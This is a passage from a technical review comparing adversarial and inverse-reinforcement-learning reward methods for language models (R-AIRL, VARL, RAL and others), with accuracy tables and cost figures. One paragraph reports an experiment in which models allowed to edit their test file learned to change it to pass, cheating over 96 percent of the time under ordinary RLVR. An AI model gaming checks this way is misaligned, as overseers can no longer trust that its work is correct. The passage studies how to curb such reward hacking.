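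They tested three models on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (questions drawn from medical exams). The table shows accuracy with the sparse reward and with reinforcement learning on a real checker.

| Task and model | SFT | R-AIRL, sparse | Real checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
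| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine settings, but only the three gains on GSM8K exceeded the margins of error. Even those gains may partly reflect a weak baseline, because training a model to copy short human solutions can make it worse if it could already solve such problems in its own way.

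Sparse rewards usually worked best. Dense rewards should in principle give more guidance by showing where a solution went wrong, but they also pass on every mistake the critic makes about a single token. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8 percent accuracy on GSM8K with the sparse reward and 38.4 percent with the dense one. The learned reward can keep rising during such a run while accuracy doesn't.

Much of the method's performance depends on the agreement rule. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31 percent without the rule and 56 percent with it. The rule also raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding the corrupted solutions raised it to 0.54.

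But a program that compares the model's final answer with the expert's is very close to a checker. The answers on these tasks are numbers or option letters, so an answer that matches a competent expert's is effectively correct. A developer who can make that comparison can use it directly as the reward, and the last column shows that a direct checker did better in all nine settings. The comparison doesn't work for open-ended medical advice, where good answers can be worded differently. R-AIRL therefore provides little evidence about the tasks for which a learned reward would be most valuable.

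The method does provide a score for the steps of a solution. Fanconi and colleagues inserted single errors into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the dense reward. With the Llama model, that drop came within one token of the error 65.8 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent by chance. They also had each trained model write 16 solutions to a problem and picked the one with the highest reward, which raised accuracy over a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense run that had failed, but that model still scored well below SFT.

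### A critic beside a checker

A checker and a set of demonstrations often cover different things. A program can run the tests on a bug fix but can't tell whether a programmer would want to read the code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two by multiplication:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[\text{the checker accepts } y]\cdot D(x,y)$$

where $D$ is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. Their method is called VARL.

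Using $D$ itself as the reward, instead of the log-odds used in adversarial IRL, keeps correct answers from earning less than failed ones. For example, a correct bug fix that looks machine-written might have $D=0.1$. Its log-odds are −2.2, which is less than the 0 that a failed fix earns, so a policy rewarded with log-odds would learn to avoid being correct. $D$ is always between 0 and 1, which also makes the rewards less noisy.

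Damani and colleagues first tested bug fixing with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 22,000 faulty programs paired with human repairs. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as RLVR. The RLVR model mostly rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to in its prompt. The VARL model made small, local edits, with a distribution of sizes that closely matched the human repairs.

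No program can check the quality of a story, so an AI judge accepted the stories it rated above a human one. VARL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent, according to a different, stronger judge. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones.

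In the last task, the model had to write an arithmetic solution as a small program, and it was deliberately allowed to edit the test file that checked the program. Models trained with ordinary RLVR soon learned to change the test. So did models trained with versions of RLVR that started from SFT and added a KL penalty, which cheated more than 96 percent of the time. Models trained with VARL cheated about 1 percent of the time, and their true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, close to what reinforcement learning achieved with a checker the model couldn't edit.

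It did this even though 10 percent of the demonstrations were cheating solutions. The discriminator can still help because it scores cheating lower as cheating becomes more common. Suppose half of the policy's accepted solutions cheat. An ideal discriminator that uses only this feature gives a cheating solution $0.1/(0.1+0.5)=0.17$ and an honest one $0.9/(0.9+0.5)=0.64$. In the actual run, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost nothing. The discriminator's protection would disappear if most of the demonstrations were cheating solutions too.

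Style was a problem here too. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied mainly on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by having another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, then showing the discriminator only the summary. PARED's named features serve the same purpose.

### When a critic can replace the checker

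Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing, this produced small, human-looking edits but did not improve accuracy. It did not raise accuracy much on the arithmetic task either. These results seem to contradict RARO, which learned to solve arithmetic puzzles without a checker.

The VARL discriminator reads one program and immediately outputs a score, whereas RARO's critic reasons at length with access to the expert's answer and is prompted to look for the correct answer. When Cai and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the comparison with the expert's answer, most or all of the gain over SFT disappeared. Bugs are also harder to judge by reading than sums are. A reader can see a small edit to a program but has to trace or run the program to find out whether it works.

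A later experiment complicates any explanation based on those differences. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used a critic that judges one answer at a time and outputs a single token without reasoning, much like VARL's discriminator. Unlike Cai and colleagues, they kept the critic separate from the policy, which let them use a larger critic. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), matched RLVR on multiplying four-digit numbers and on working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text code for its structure. On the arithmetic task with the editable test file, a 32-billion-parameter critic trained on expert answers alone led to better results than the checker did after 4,000 training steps.

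VARL trained on that task for about 117 steps, making one pass through 15,000 examples at 128 per step. The steps in the two projects may differ in size, and Bou and colleagues used newer models that already knew how to reason. Even so, VARL's discriminator may have failed mostly because it was small and trained for few steps. Reasoning and comparison could make a small critic more effective, though nobody has tested this directly.

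Bou and colleagues' explanation for why time helps is that superficial differences disappear first, because they are the easiest for both the policy and the critic to learn. In multiplication, the critic might begin by detecting products with too few digits. Once the policy fixes that, length is no longer informative, and the critic has to use the size of the number and eventually the individual digits.

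Their comparison favors RAL in one respect, because they trained it for longer than the RLVR runs. They argue that a learned reward needs the extra time. The three tasks also leave almost no room for style, since each answer is a number, an expression or a formula. The tasks are therefore a clean test of whether a critic can learn correctness, but a poor guide to long answers, where style gives the critic many more cues unrelated to correctness.

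In a more open task, models wrote abstracts for real research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, based on the grants' titles. Scientists and AI judges found RAL's abstracts harder to tell from the real ones than those of leading commercial models. This shows that training with a critic can make a model write like the experts, but a convincing abstract can still describe a poor study.

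### Closed teachers and simpler relatives

Adversarial training is also used when the expert, or teacher, is a commercial model. The provider may return only text, without the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, so developers usually use SFT on the teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye and colleagues instead train a discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student learns from those scores on its own text. They report that this consistently beats SFT on the teacher's answers and brings the student close to the teacher's performance. According to *SODA* (2026), the method requires a round of SFT for the student and a round of training on pairs for the discriminator before adversarial training begins.

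*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model on its own text, but without a contest between policy and critic. The model continues human texts and is rewarded when the features of its continuations match those of the originals. The features come from a fixed language model, so the target doesn't change during training. The method is close to Abbeel and Ng's from 2004, which matched feature totals, but it uses a network's internal features instead of features such as lanes and collisions. In coding and translation, it matched RLVR and beat SFT on accuracy without using a checker.

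In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a critic without training a policy against it. They show a model an expert's action next to one that the untrained model proposed, and reward it for picking the expert's. The same model then chooses actions itself. On three agent benchmarks, including shopping on a simulated website, this added 5.85 points on average over plain imitation. Because the alternatives all come from the initial model, the developer can collect them once and reuse them. The results of both methods suggest that part of the benefit of IRL is available without training two opponents at once.

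### The added cost where reinforcement learning is routine

A developer who uses RLVR already pays for generating text during training, so the relevant question is how much the critic adds. Cai and colleagues timed both methods on the same hardware:

| Task | RLVR, seconds per step | RARO, seconds per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 270 | 310 | 15% |
| DeepMath | 250 | 330 | 32% |

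The increase is small because the two roles share a network and a batch. RARO adds more compute by needing more steps than RLVR, since the critic has to learn what to reward before it is much use. If it needed twice as many steps on DeepMath, the whole run would take about 2.6 times as much compute. A separate critic of 32 billion parameters adds still more. Still, these are multiples of a run that developers already carry out, and the extra compute provides a reward for tasks where RLVR isn't possible. None of these methods uses nested optimisation in its original form.

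Stability is a more serious worry. RARO trained smoothly on mathematics, but on poems its rewards and the quality of its output swung widely, although the trend was upward. (For poems, the critic's reward for a tie was 0.5, no more than a guess earns, which may have made the swings worse.) Damani and colleagues write that they reduced instability through engineering but did not eliminate it. RARO, R-AIRL and VARL all rely on replay buffers, and RAL added one for the grant abstracts. VARL and RAL also stop updating the critic whenever it gets too far ahead of the policy, a step RLVR doesn't need because it has no critic.

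The experiments are also small. The policies in RARO, R-AIRL and VARL had at most 8 billion parameters, and RARO's could use only 2,048 tokens for reasoning during training. Cai and colleagues leave larger models, and models that already reason well, to future work. RAL, a research project at the company Edison Scientific, has the largest critic in this line of research, with 32 billion parameters. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon did not train against a critic of this kind.

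Another option for tasks without a checker is to have a strong model grade the answers. RARO's experiments compare RARO with SFT, DPO and RLVR, but not with training on such grades. The closest comparison is VARL's story-writing experiment, where training on the grader alone produced the higher win rate but stories less like human writing. Bou and colleagues argue that models can learn to exploit a fixed grader during training and that good rubrics are hard to write. A critic trained alongside the policy avoids the need for a rubric but requires many expert answers. RARO used between 40,000 and 131,000 examples per task, VARL between 15,000 and 25,000, and R-AIRL about 7,000 for its medical questions, where it could also compare final answers. A developer with 5,000 physician answers and no final answers to compare would have less to work with than any of these experiments had.
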